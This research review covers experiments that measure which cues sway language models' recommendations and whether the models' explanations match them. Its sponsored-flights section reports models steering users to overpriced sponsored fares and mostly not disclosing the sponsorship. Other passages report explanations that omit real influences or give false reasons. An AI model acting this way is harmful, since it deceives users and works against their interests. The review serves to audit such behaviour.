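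The experiment also needs to randomize everything else that could sway the model, starting with the order of the options. Reusens and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, which makes its cue weights impossible to estimate. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a set of shopping experiments on 17 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano responded only weakly to product ratings but strongly to the order of the products. A cue can therefore get a low weight because position overrides it, even if it would influence the model's choices otherwise. Randomizing the order removes the bias on average without adding calls. Showing every pair in both orders doubles the calls but shows which recommendations depend on position.

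The order of the cues within an option, the names used and the wording of the request can also affect the choices. Freedman and Toni showed each pair in two attribute orders and swapped the options in each. Baig and colleagues drew hotel names from a pool of 40 bland ones and embedded the request in nine templates. The names still had a small but statistically significant effect on the choices, but this did not bias the cue weights because the researchers had assigned names independently of the other cues.

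### Thousands of answers from one respondent

In a human conjoint study, hundreds of people each make a few choices. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* found that the quality of people's answers declined only slightly over as many as 30 tasks. A model can answer 3,000 questions, each in a new conversation, but it is still one respondent, so the results describe how that version of the model decides across cases and don't generalize to other models. For this reason, Reusens and colleagues fitted a separate equation to each model instead of using *mixed logit*, a method that estimates how weights vary across a population. Telling the model that the user is a student or a business traveller adds a cue to the experiment, but the model is still the only respondent.

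A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness a model uses when generating text. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so a job it would otherwise recommend 60% of the time is recommended every time. Researchers sometimes choose this setting to reduce noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless temperature 0 is what they want to study. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, averaging two thirds. At temperature 0, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0, which raises the average to three quarters. Cue effects can shift in the same way, because a slight preference becomes a certain choice. The best default is the temperature at which people use the model, with a smaller run at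 another setting as a check.

Asking the same question again is not the same as asking a new one. With *n* cases and *K* answers to each, the variance of an average result is

variance = (variation between cases + random variation within a case / *K*) / *n*

Repeats shrink only the second term. In another of Miller's examples, getting two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Using the same calls for twice as many questions would cut it by half. Repeats achieve almost nothing when the model is consistent, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, where only 2.48% of the cases received different scores across the three runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested the trade-off on a multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times produced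 errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as allocating the same budget according to a pilot study, which favoured new questions first and then new wordings. Repeats are still useful for measuring the model's consistency, but a few on a separate sample of about 100 cases are enough.

When a model's provider reveals the probability of each possible next token, one call can replace many repeats. If the answer is a single letter, the researcher can read off, for example, that the model had a 60% chance of recommending the first job. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

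Repeated material also makes results look more certain than they are. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its random error, and the usual formula assumes that every observation is independent. Suppose you show a fully consistent model each choice set (the options shown together) five times. The formula counts five times as much evidence as there is, so the standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. *Clustered* standard errors correct this by grouping all observations from one choice set. They are also needed when one choice set appears in several paraphrases or goes to several models. Miller found that clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test where many questions shared a passage.

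Another solution is to recompute the result many times on random samples of the cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases for the same reason. Options within a choice set are also dependent, because picking one rules out the others, but this dependence has little effect on the standard errors if the experimenter drew each option's levels separately.

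Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters to be reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues clustered theirs by project description, and 16 descriptions may be too few. Similarly, eight paraphrases are a small sample of the ways users might ask for advice, however many jobs the experimenter puts into each one.

### Choosing a statistical model

Statisticians call an ordinary regression on yes-or-no choices a *linear probability model*. When profiles are randomized, it estimates average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which are easy to interpret. Its predictions for individual cases can fall below 0% or above 100%, but this matters little if the aim is to measure average effects.

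*Conditional logit* represents the choice as a noisy comparison of weighted sums. For two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ) / s))

Each d is the difference between A and B on one cue, each w is that cue's weight, and s is the amount of noise in the choices. The logit form keeps predictions between 0 and 1 and makes it easy to calculate how much of one cue would compensate for another. But we can estimate only w/s from the data, not w and s separately. Suppose two models both give pay a weight of 2 and family time a weight of 1, but the noise is 1 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. The logit coefficients will be 2 and 1 for the first model and 8 and 4 for the second. The second model's coefficients are four times as large only because its choices are less noisy, so a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives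 a cue more weight.

The hotel-room experiment shows how misleading this can be. Reusens and colleagues obtained these figures for access to the hotel club:

| Model | Coefficient on club access | Coefficient on price | Value of club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Gemini has by far the largest coefficient on club access, yet its recommendations trade away the least money for that access. Dividing each model's club-access coefficient by its price coefficient cancels the effect of noise and reverses the order. The models answered at temperature 0, so this "noise" is mostly whatever the weighted sum doesn't capture.

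Baig and colleagues prefer AMCEs for comparing models because percentage points mean the same thing for every model. But a shared unit only partly solves the problem of noise. A model that chose nearly at random would have small AMCEs for every cue, whatever its priorities. With either method, ratios and rankings are therefore safer than raw effects for comparing priorities.

Logit also fails when one cue fully determines the choice. When the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini-3.1-Pro always chose the cheaper room. No finite coefficient fits such data best, since a larger one always fits slightly better. Researchers can still compute an AMCE, or simply report that the model always picked the lower price.

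A researcher with thousands of choices from one model does not need the hierarchical Bayesian method that Cash and Oppenheimer used on people. The method could help compare dozens of models on a small budget, but it pulls each model's estimates towards the group average and so would understate the differences between models.

The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) distinguishes between studying preferences and studying what makes a profile more likely to be selected. AMCEs measure the second directly. They are enough to check whether a model recommends job adverts with higher pay more often. Claims about the model's priorities also require evidence that its trade-offs are similar in different sets of jobs.

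### Getting the model's own account

Users see the explanations that come with a recommendation. The researcher can code which cues these explanations mention, using a list of keywords or a second model. But a two-sentence explanation has no room for eight cues, so a cue may have a low mention rate only because it ranked third. Asking the model to rate every cue removes the space limit, but may prompt it to acknowledge cues it would never have brought up. With ratings from 1 to 9, the model can call every cue important, whereas percentages that sum to 100 force a trade-off and are easier to compare with importance shares.

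The order of the choice and the explanation also matters. An explanation given after the choice cannot have influenced it, but may be a justification made up to fit. Asking for the explanation first could change the weights the researcher is trying to measure, because the model then generates its choice with the explanation in its context. Baig and colleagues asked for the choice first in their main experiment and reversed the order in a smaller one, and no effect changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The distinction is less clear for models that write hidden reasoning before any visible answer, because the recommendation is not the first thing they produce.

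The researcher can ask the model for its account of the weights in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, the model can see its recommendation and may defend it. In a new one, it has no choices to recall, so a question such as "how much weight did you give to pay?" makes little sense. The researcher can instead ask how the model would weigh the cues, but the answer is a prediction of its own behaviour. Pasting in a record of its earlier choices would let it infer the weights, as the outside observers did in Morris and colleagues' study of people.

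Freedman and Toni compared two of these approaches. Models first named the most important attribute along with their choice. In a separate conversation, they received the same pair and scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was, without making a choice. Across four families of small models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, the named attribute matched the most influential attribute in the regression 61.0% of the time, and the highest-scoring attribute matched it 61.3% of the time. At least in this task, asking in a new conversation made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

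Asking the model why it rejected an option allows a more direct test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), models explained their rejection by naming something the candidate's profile lacked. The experimenter could then add a sentence supplying the missing fact and check whether it changed the choice more than an irrelevant sentence did. This tests one reason in one case, so it complements average weights but can't replace them.

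### Deciding how to measure the gap

The researcher should choose the measure of the gap before seeing the data, because the choice can determine the result, as it did for Slovic's brokers.

A *rank correlation* compares the order of the cues by estimated weight with their order by reported weight or mention rate. A single model supplies only one pair of rankings, and with eight cues, two unrelated rankings will correlate at 0.74 or more, positively or negatively, about 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the model's account tracks its behaviour. The correlation also doesn't show which cues differ in rank.

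To measure agreement on the top cue, the analyst takes each choice, multiplies each cue's coefficient by the difference between the options on that cue, finds the cue that pushed hardest towards the chosen option, and checks whether the model named it. This method can exaggerate the mismatch when two cues are nearly tied. Freedman and Toni found disagreement in 42% of the cases where the top two cues were closest and 11% of those where they were furthest apart. The 11% figure is better evidence of a real mismatch.

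Another approach is to make two separate lists: cues that change the recommendation but rarely appear in explanations, and cues that often appear in explanations but don't change the recommendation. A hidden influence may lead a user to take a job for reasons they would reject, while a cited cue that has no effect gives false reassurance. Both lists require somewhat arbitrary thresholds. The second also requires evidence that an effect is small. A non-significant result does not provide this, but an *equivalence test* can, by checking whether the estimate and its margin of error lie entirely within limits set in advance.

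If the model has reported numerical weights, the researcher can also calculate how often the reported and estimated weights would lead to different recommendations. Cash and Oppenheimer used this measure alongside the average distance between the two sets of weights. The distance is hard to interpret. It averaged 0.34 for real participants in their first study, while simulated people choosing at random scored between 0.42 and 0.46. The share of changed recommendations has a clear practical meaning, but researchers can't calculate it from mention rates.

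### A specification for the job-advice experiment

The user has two job offers, states no priorities and asks which one to accept. Each offer has seven cues, with levels drawn independently and at random.

| Cue | Levels | Value it is meant to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $60,000, $75,000 or $90,000 | Money |
| Working week | 38, 45 or 52 hours | Time for family |
| Commute | 15, 35 or 55 minutes | Time for family |
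| Employer's record | Inspectors found that it treated customers honestly, or that it misled them | Honesty |
| Contract | Permanent or two years | Security |
| Training | Paid for by the employer or by employees | Learning |
| Reference number | Odd or even | None |

Leaving aside the reference number, there are 216 different offers, so a full factorial rating task would take little compute. The main experiment uses forced choices instead because they match the user's question. In about a quarter of the pairs, one offer will be at least as good as the other on all six remaining cues. The main analysis includes these pairs, and a second analysis leaves them out.

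The model receives each of 2,400 different pairs of offers once, in a new conversation and at its usual temperature. Each of eight wordings of the request is used for 300 pairs, and the offers and the cues each appear in random order. The model gives its choice first and then explains it in up to two sentences.

A rough formula gives the smallest effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

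smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / m)

Here p is the average chance that an option wins, which is 0.5 for pairs, and m is the number of options showing each level. The 2,400 pairs contain 4,800 offers, so each salary appears in about 1,600 of them and the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.5 / 1,600), or 5 percentage points. For two-level cues, m is 2,400 and the smallest detectable effect is 4 points. We can check the formula against the hotel experiment, which had about 7,560 hotels at each level of a two-level cue, each with a one-in-five chance of winning. The formula gives 1.8 points, and Baig and colleagues' simulations gave 1.8 to 1.9.

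A common rule of thumb, built into the tool *cjpwr*, is to have at least 500 options per level and ideally 1,000. In a two-option task, the smallest detectable effects at those sizes are about 9 and 6 points, respectively. Detecting an interaction between two two-level cues takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an average effect of the same size, so this experiment could detect only interactions of about 8 points or more. *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments* (Schuessler and Freitag, 2020) gives power formulas for both average effects and interactions.

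Four smaller runs reuse pairs from the main experiment. In three of them, the model answers 400 pairs each, with one change per run: it gives the explanation first, has "neither" as an option, or answers in free text. In the fourth, it answers 100 pairs four more times to measure consistency. Separately, the model reports its weights 200 times, each in a new conversation with the cues in random order, half as ratings and half as percentages. The whole experiment takes 4,200 calls. Each run of 400 pairs can detect only effects of about 10 points or more, so it would miss a subtle change in the weights.

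The analysis uses a linear probability model, with standard errors clustered by pair wherever a pair appears more than once. A cue counts as an unmentioned influence if its effect on the recommendation is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, and fewer than 10% of the explanations mention it. It counts as an uninfluential mention if at least 25% of the explanations mention it and an equivalence test places its effect within 5 points of zero. If a two-level cue has no effect, the experiment has about a 93% chance of showing that its effect is within 5 points of zero.

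## Experiments that estimate what moves a model's choices

Many studies have estimated a language model's cue weights without systematically comparing them with the reasons the model gives, so on their own they can't reveal a gap between stated and estimated weights. They do show which facts change a model's choices and by how much, and most have human choices to compare the weights with.

### The Moral Machine dilemmas

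The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerves. The groups can differ in species (people or pets), number, age, gender, social status and physical fitness. The cases also vary in whether those at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare a group.

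In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave 50,000 of these dilemmas each to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. Each model had to pick the better outcome, and Takemoto computed an AMCE for every factor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the most weight to saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Human participants also weighted both heavily. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it why, it often replied that its choice would kill fewer people, even when the groups were the same size or it had just sacrificed the larger one. Takemoto examined selected cases informally and did not count how often this happened.

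*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52 models. It found that the weight a model gives a factor can change greatly between versions of the same product. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were obeying the law, with an AMCE of 0.7, but later versions were nearly neutral. Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, while its successor, 002, favoured pedestrians by the same amount. Updates did not reliably make models' choices more like people's. Claude Sonnet became more similar to the human participants between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku became less similar.

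To compare a whole set of weights with the human one, these studies use the *Euclidean distance* between the two lists of AMCEs:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Each m is the model's AMCE for one of the nine factors, and each h is the human AMCE for the same factor. D is zero only if the model matches the human average on all nine.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) calculated D, the distance from the human average, for 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those using extended reasoning answered 5,000. Distance was proportional to size to the power of −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to the human average. Size explained half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50), although the sizes of the proprietary models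 are only estimates. Extended reasoning also went with a smaller distance, especially in small models. Release date made no difference once Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025.

The distance D does not show whether a model exaggerates a human preference or opposes it. People's AMCE for saving humans over pets is about 0.6, and GPT-4's is above 0.9. For saving the physically fit, people's is 0.2 and GPT-4's is −0.1. Both differences are about 0.3, so they add about the same amount to D, even though GPT-4 shares the first preference and reverses the second. The distance can also change little when a model completely reverses its own preference. When Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favoring passengers to favoring pedestrians, its difference from the human value of 0.1 fell only from 0.8 to 0.6.

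Inconsistent choices also increase the distance, because they pull a model's AMCEs towards zero whatever its priorities. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models responding more reliably to the facts of the case, rather than from a change in their priorities.

### Hiring, hotel rooms and immigration

Chatbot users are unlikely to ask about anything like the dilemmas, and selecting a job candidate is closer to what they do ask. In the January 2026 hiring experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score freelance software developers out of 10, and measured each effect against a freelancer who fits the project perfectly.

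| Change to the ideal freelancer | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | Less than 0.01, not significant |

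A weighted sum of the cues explained 90% of the variation in scores, and a more flexible statistical model that allowed for interactions explained 93%. The average effect of an Arabic-sounding name was tiny, but it combined two opposing effects. Such a name lowered the score of an otherwise ideal profile by 0.026 points but reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071 points. Skills and demographic characteristics both had more influence when the language model ranked candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time.

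The penalty for a low daily rate shows why a cue's weight doesn't identify a value. A client who cares about cost should welcome a cheap freelancer, but some of the model's explanations treated a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. The model may therefore have used the rate to judge competence as well as cost. Hoffmann and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on human recruiters, but they propose a design in which recruiters' ratings would determine which real freelancers they are shown, giving them a reason to answer truthfully.

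In their February 2026 experiment, Reusens and colleagues used 240 choices to estimate how much three models would pay for each feature of a hotel room. They compared these estimates with the results of a 2015 study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
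| Hotel club access | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

People valued the view about six times as much as a refundable booking, while all three models gave more weight to the refundable booking. The order is more reliable than the amounts, since the value of club access for Llama fell by more than half when the prompt described it more briefly. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale for interpreting the models' trade-offs. A cautious travel assistant might have good reason to give refunds more weight than guests do.

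Information about the user changed the weights far more than the choice of model did. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's value for club access reached HK$92,562, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. The figure is so high because the calculation divides by the weight on price, which had fallen almost to zero. Giving price so little weight is reasonable when the user isn't paying.

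Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, combined a choice experiment with interviews of the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from November 2023 and April 2024, played a US immigration officer and chose between two applicants 10,000 times. The nine cues, including education, language, profession and country of origin, came from an earlier experiment on Americans. These are some of the logit coefficients:

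| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job contract, not just plans to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Doctor, not janitor | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Woman, not man | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| From Iraq, not India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

GPT-4's coefficient for gender is four times the human one, but most of its other coefficients are larger too. Relative to the advantage of being a doctor, gender counted about equally for people (0.13 / 0.74 = 0.18), GPT-3.5 (0.17) and GPT-4 (0.19). The difference in the treatment of Iraqi applicants is real, because it is between a penalty and an advantage, and rescaling coefficients cannot change their sign.

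Mao and Zhao also report that a job contract made GPT-4 97.5% more likely to accept an applicant. This figure compares two applicants who are identical in every other way. A coefficient of 4.39 means that GPT-4 chooses the one with the contract 98.8% of the time and the other 1.2%. The AMCE would be smaller, because randomly paired applicants also differ in other ways that often affect the choice.

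In its interview, GPT-3.5 replied that gender "should not influence immigration decisions", but its coefficient implies that it would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 58% of the time. The reply is a principle about how officers ought to decide, which a model could endorse without describing its own behaviour, so the mismatch may not be a stated-estimated gap. Mao and Zhao also asked both models to rank the cues by importance, but they used the rankings to interpret the choices and did not score them against the estimated weights.

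### Life stories and kidneys

Lists of attributes are easy to analyse but unlike most of what people tell an adviser. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) put the attributes into prose. They started from 28 invented life stories, each three to five paragraphs long, and randomly varied the main character's income, age at death and year of birth. Some versions also had a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. A sample of 2,907 people, weighted to represent American adults, read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same kind of choice for 21,270 different pairs, once answering immediately and once after reasoning.

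Two people who read the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. It did better than another person partly because it was more consistent. People who saw a pair again after four weeks made the same choice 74% of the time, compared with about 92% for the model's immediate answers. People's tastes also differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for inconsistency, an average of 20% of people prefer the less popular life in a pair. A model that always picks the more popular life will therefore predict a random person's choice better than another random person would. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

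However, reasoning made the model worse at matching people's trade-offs. The researchers converted the weights into money, using income in place of a price. In its immediate answers, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and the absence of hardship at work about 30% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. After reasoning, it valued a longer life about 125% more than people did and the absence of hardship about 75% more, and the difference for a longer life was significant. The order of the stories also shifted the model's immediate answers five times as much as it shifted people's, and in the opposite direction.

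Disagreement between people is central to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study of kidney allocation. The researchers presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to a Penn State University article of the same name (Fetzer, 2026). Nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers reused sets of cases from earlier experiments with people, so most of the results are comparisons of priorities rather than estimated weights.

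One set of patient profiles combined three cues: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission), giving eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but they could favour an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. An average weight would not reveal that, in these four models, no advantage on the other cues could outweigh the deciding one.

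Another set included the number of family members who depended on each patient. When patients differed only in this number, most people chose the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. In a third set, designed to divide people, most models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

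The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs in the set with dependents, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it regularly, but models almost never did. Training four smaller models on human decisions made them choose the coin more often, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

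Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many answers from one model with answers from many people, which may seem unfair. They argue that this is the relevant comparison when a single system makes recommendations repeatedly. Hundreds of human advisers would disagree about a hard case, so no single set of priorities would decide every time, but one model used everywhere could apply the same priorities to every patient.

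### Status quo bias and sponsored products

Most of the cues so far are ones a reasonable adviser might consider. Others, such as whether a plan is already in place, deserve little weight, or at least a mention when they affect the advice. Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested 11 models on more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, using nearly 55,000 prompts. Asked whether to go ahead with a policy, the models said yes 70% of the time if it already existed and 34% if it was new, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). The models also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

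Some preference for existing plans is sensible, because changing course has drawbacks and an existing plan has usually survived some scrutiny. The 36-point difference could reflect these reasons, bias or both, and there is no human figure to compare it with. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate experiment on moral dilemmas, in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. That tendency can't explain the Waterloo difference, though, because it would lower both percentages.

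Defaults can affect agents that act for users as well as chatbots that advise them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operate software through its graphical interface, and all were highly susceptible to nudges built into it. Resistance to preselected options appeared mainly when the largest models reasoned. Reasoning changed which kinds of nudges worked best but didn't eliminate their influence.

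Brand names are another influence that users might not want. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor needed a customer rating less than 0.1 stars higher to remove this advantage. A cue can therefore decide every choice between otherwise equal products even if a small difference in ratings is enough to outweigh it.

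Sponsorship had a much stronger effect in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, an April 2026 experiment in which 23 models helped users book flights. Each model's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Wu, Liu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random so that brand preferences would not distort the result. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

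The sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, so these rates measure how models balance sponsorship against price, not how much weight they give to each separately. The rates also partly measure obedience, because a model that recommends the sponsored flight may be giving weight to the company's wishes, which it was told about, rather than treating sponsorship as a sign of quality. The user is directed to the higher fare in either case.

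The user's apparent wealth affected how often models recommended the sponsored flight. They recommended it to 64% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Richer users gain nothing from paying double for an equivalent flight, though there is some logic in giving price less weight for them.

Models that seldom recommended sponsored options did not necessarily disclose the sponsorship when they did. In a separate test of disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to mention that sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. Users could not tell from those answers that sponsorship had affected the advice.

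*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the sponsorship experiments on twelve models and reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. This remedy did not apply to sponsored products that would harm the user. How much sponsorship affects a recommendation therefore depends on how the user asks as well as on the model.

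### Which weights recur and where models differ

In both selection tasks, the models' choices depend most on signs that someone will be productive, namely experience for freelancers and a job contract for immigrants. Gender and origin have small average effects by comparison. In the hotel experiments by Reusens and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues, a higher price made the larger models less likely to choose a room or hotel, as it should. An option's position also affects many models' choices, although the size and direction of the effect vary.

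Another recurring result is that models have the same preferences as people but hold them more strongly. The human figure is an average over people who disagree, so this comparison alone doesn't support Takemoto's 2023 suggestion that models might make more uncompromising decisions than people. If 80% of people always saved the larger group and 20% always saved the smaller one, every person would be completely uncompromising, but the human AMCE for group size would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about what the Moral Machine found. A single model that always saved the larger group would be just as uncompromising and have an AMCE of 1.

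The same caution applies to the kidney experiment, where human priorities looked flexible when Dickerson and colleagues combined everyone's choices, but individuals may have been following simple rules. About half the participants in Morris and colleagues' home-rental studies based their decisions on a single cue. A fair test of whether models are more rigid than people would compare one model with one person at a time, using enough choices from each to estimate how much weight they give each factor.

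Models differ most on cues where people's own preferences are weak or divided. In the Moral Machine studies, nearly all the larger models save people over pets, but they split over whether to save passengers or pedestrians, where the human AMCE is only 0.1. In the kidney study, models agreed with people and with each other when one patient was better on every cue, but disagreed about whether age or drinking should come first. Among recent models, rates for sponsored flights ranged from 28% to 83%. It is therefore hard to predict how a model will weigh such cues from the weights measured in another model, or even in an earlier version of the same one.

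### Models as stand-ins and models as advisers

Researchers estimate a model's weights for two purposes. In a *proxy* study, the model stands in for people, and its weights are useful if they match those a human survey would produce. In an *audit*, the model is itself an adviser or decision-maker, and its weights matter because they affect whoever relies on it.

Abdel Haq and colleagues ran a proxy study, in which they asked GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned the answers from their paper. Reusens and colleagues' hotel study is an audit. Their prompt describes an assistant that makes decisions for a user, and they state that they do not aim to simulate human preferences.

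In the immigration experiment, people penalized applicants from Iraq and GPT-4 did not. This makes GPT-4 a poor substitute for a survey of American attitudes, but few people would want an immigration adviser to copy the penalty. Order effects are also easier to handle when a model is used as a proxy, because a researcher can show each pair in both orders and average the answers, whereas a user usually gets one answer to one ordering.

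If GPT-5.4 always chose the life that most Americans prefer, it would predict majority opinion very well but give the wrong advice to the 20% who want the other life. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to matters such as work, money and risk. Neither set of details brought the model's choices meaningfully closer to that person's.

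The Moral Machine studies fall between the two purposes. They have a model decide what a car should do, as an audit would, but judge its answers by their distance from public opinion. A model at zero distance would favour people of high social status (an AMCE of about 0.3) and physically fit people (about 0.2). Takemoto's 2023 paper notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics. Whether a smaller distance is an improvement therefore depends on which human preferences a machine ought to share, which can't be determined from the estimated weights.

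## Experiments that compare estimated weights with the model's own account

A few experiments have estimated a model's cue weights and also collected the model's own account of them, with seemingly conflicting results. In a study of hotel recommendations, the models' explanations roughly followed their weights. In a second study, models named the most important attribute in a choice, and their answers matched the estimated weights about three times in five. A third study found that recent models reported their weights at least as accurately as people did. In a fourth, a model often labelled a cue as highly important even though the cue seemed to have little effect on its decisions. These differences come partly from the models and partly from what the researchers asked for and how they scored the answers.

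### Explanations for hotel recommendations

The June 2026 hotel audit by Baig and colleagues tested the most models. The researchers showed each of twelve models 3,024 sets of five invented hotels. They independently randomized seven cues: guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, whether the management replied to reviews, chain membership, nightly price and an eco-certificate. They also randomized the order of the hotels, so list position served as an eighth cue. The user was a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

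Guest rating and price had the largest average effects, at 30 percentage points or more each, followed by the eco-certificate at about 12 and the number of reviews at about 8. Chain membership reduced a hotel's chances by 1.8 points. Management replies had no detectable effect, and an equivalence test placed their effect within 1.5 points of zero.

All twelve models favoured better-rated and cheaper hotels, but the effect of the eco-certificate ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. Two models could therefore cite a hotel's environmental record in the same words when explaining a recommendation, even though it strongly influenced only one of them.

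For each model, Baig and colleagues compared the ranking of the cues by importance share with their ranking by mention rate. The rank correlation was positive for every model. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. Three cues stood out as mismatches:

| Cue | Average importance share | How often explanations mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 9.4% | Rarely |
| List position | 4.1% | At most 0.7% of the time |
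| Brand (chain or independent) | 2.0% | Up to 55% of the time, depending on the model |

The average effect of list position comes mostly from one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about 26 points more likely to recommend a hotel when it was listed first, while most of the others were nearly neutral. Across all twelve models, first place had an average advantage of about 3 points over the other four places. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for more than 2 of those points, and the average advantage among the other eleven models was about 1 point. Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations therefore hardly ever mentioned a large influence on its recommendations, but position had much less influence on the other models.

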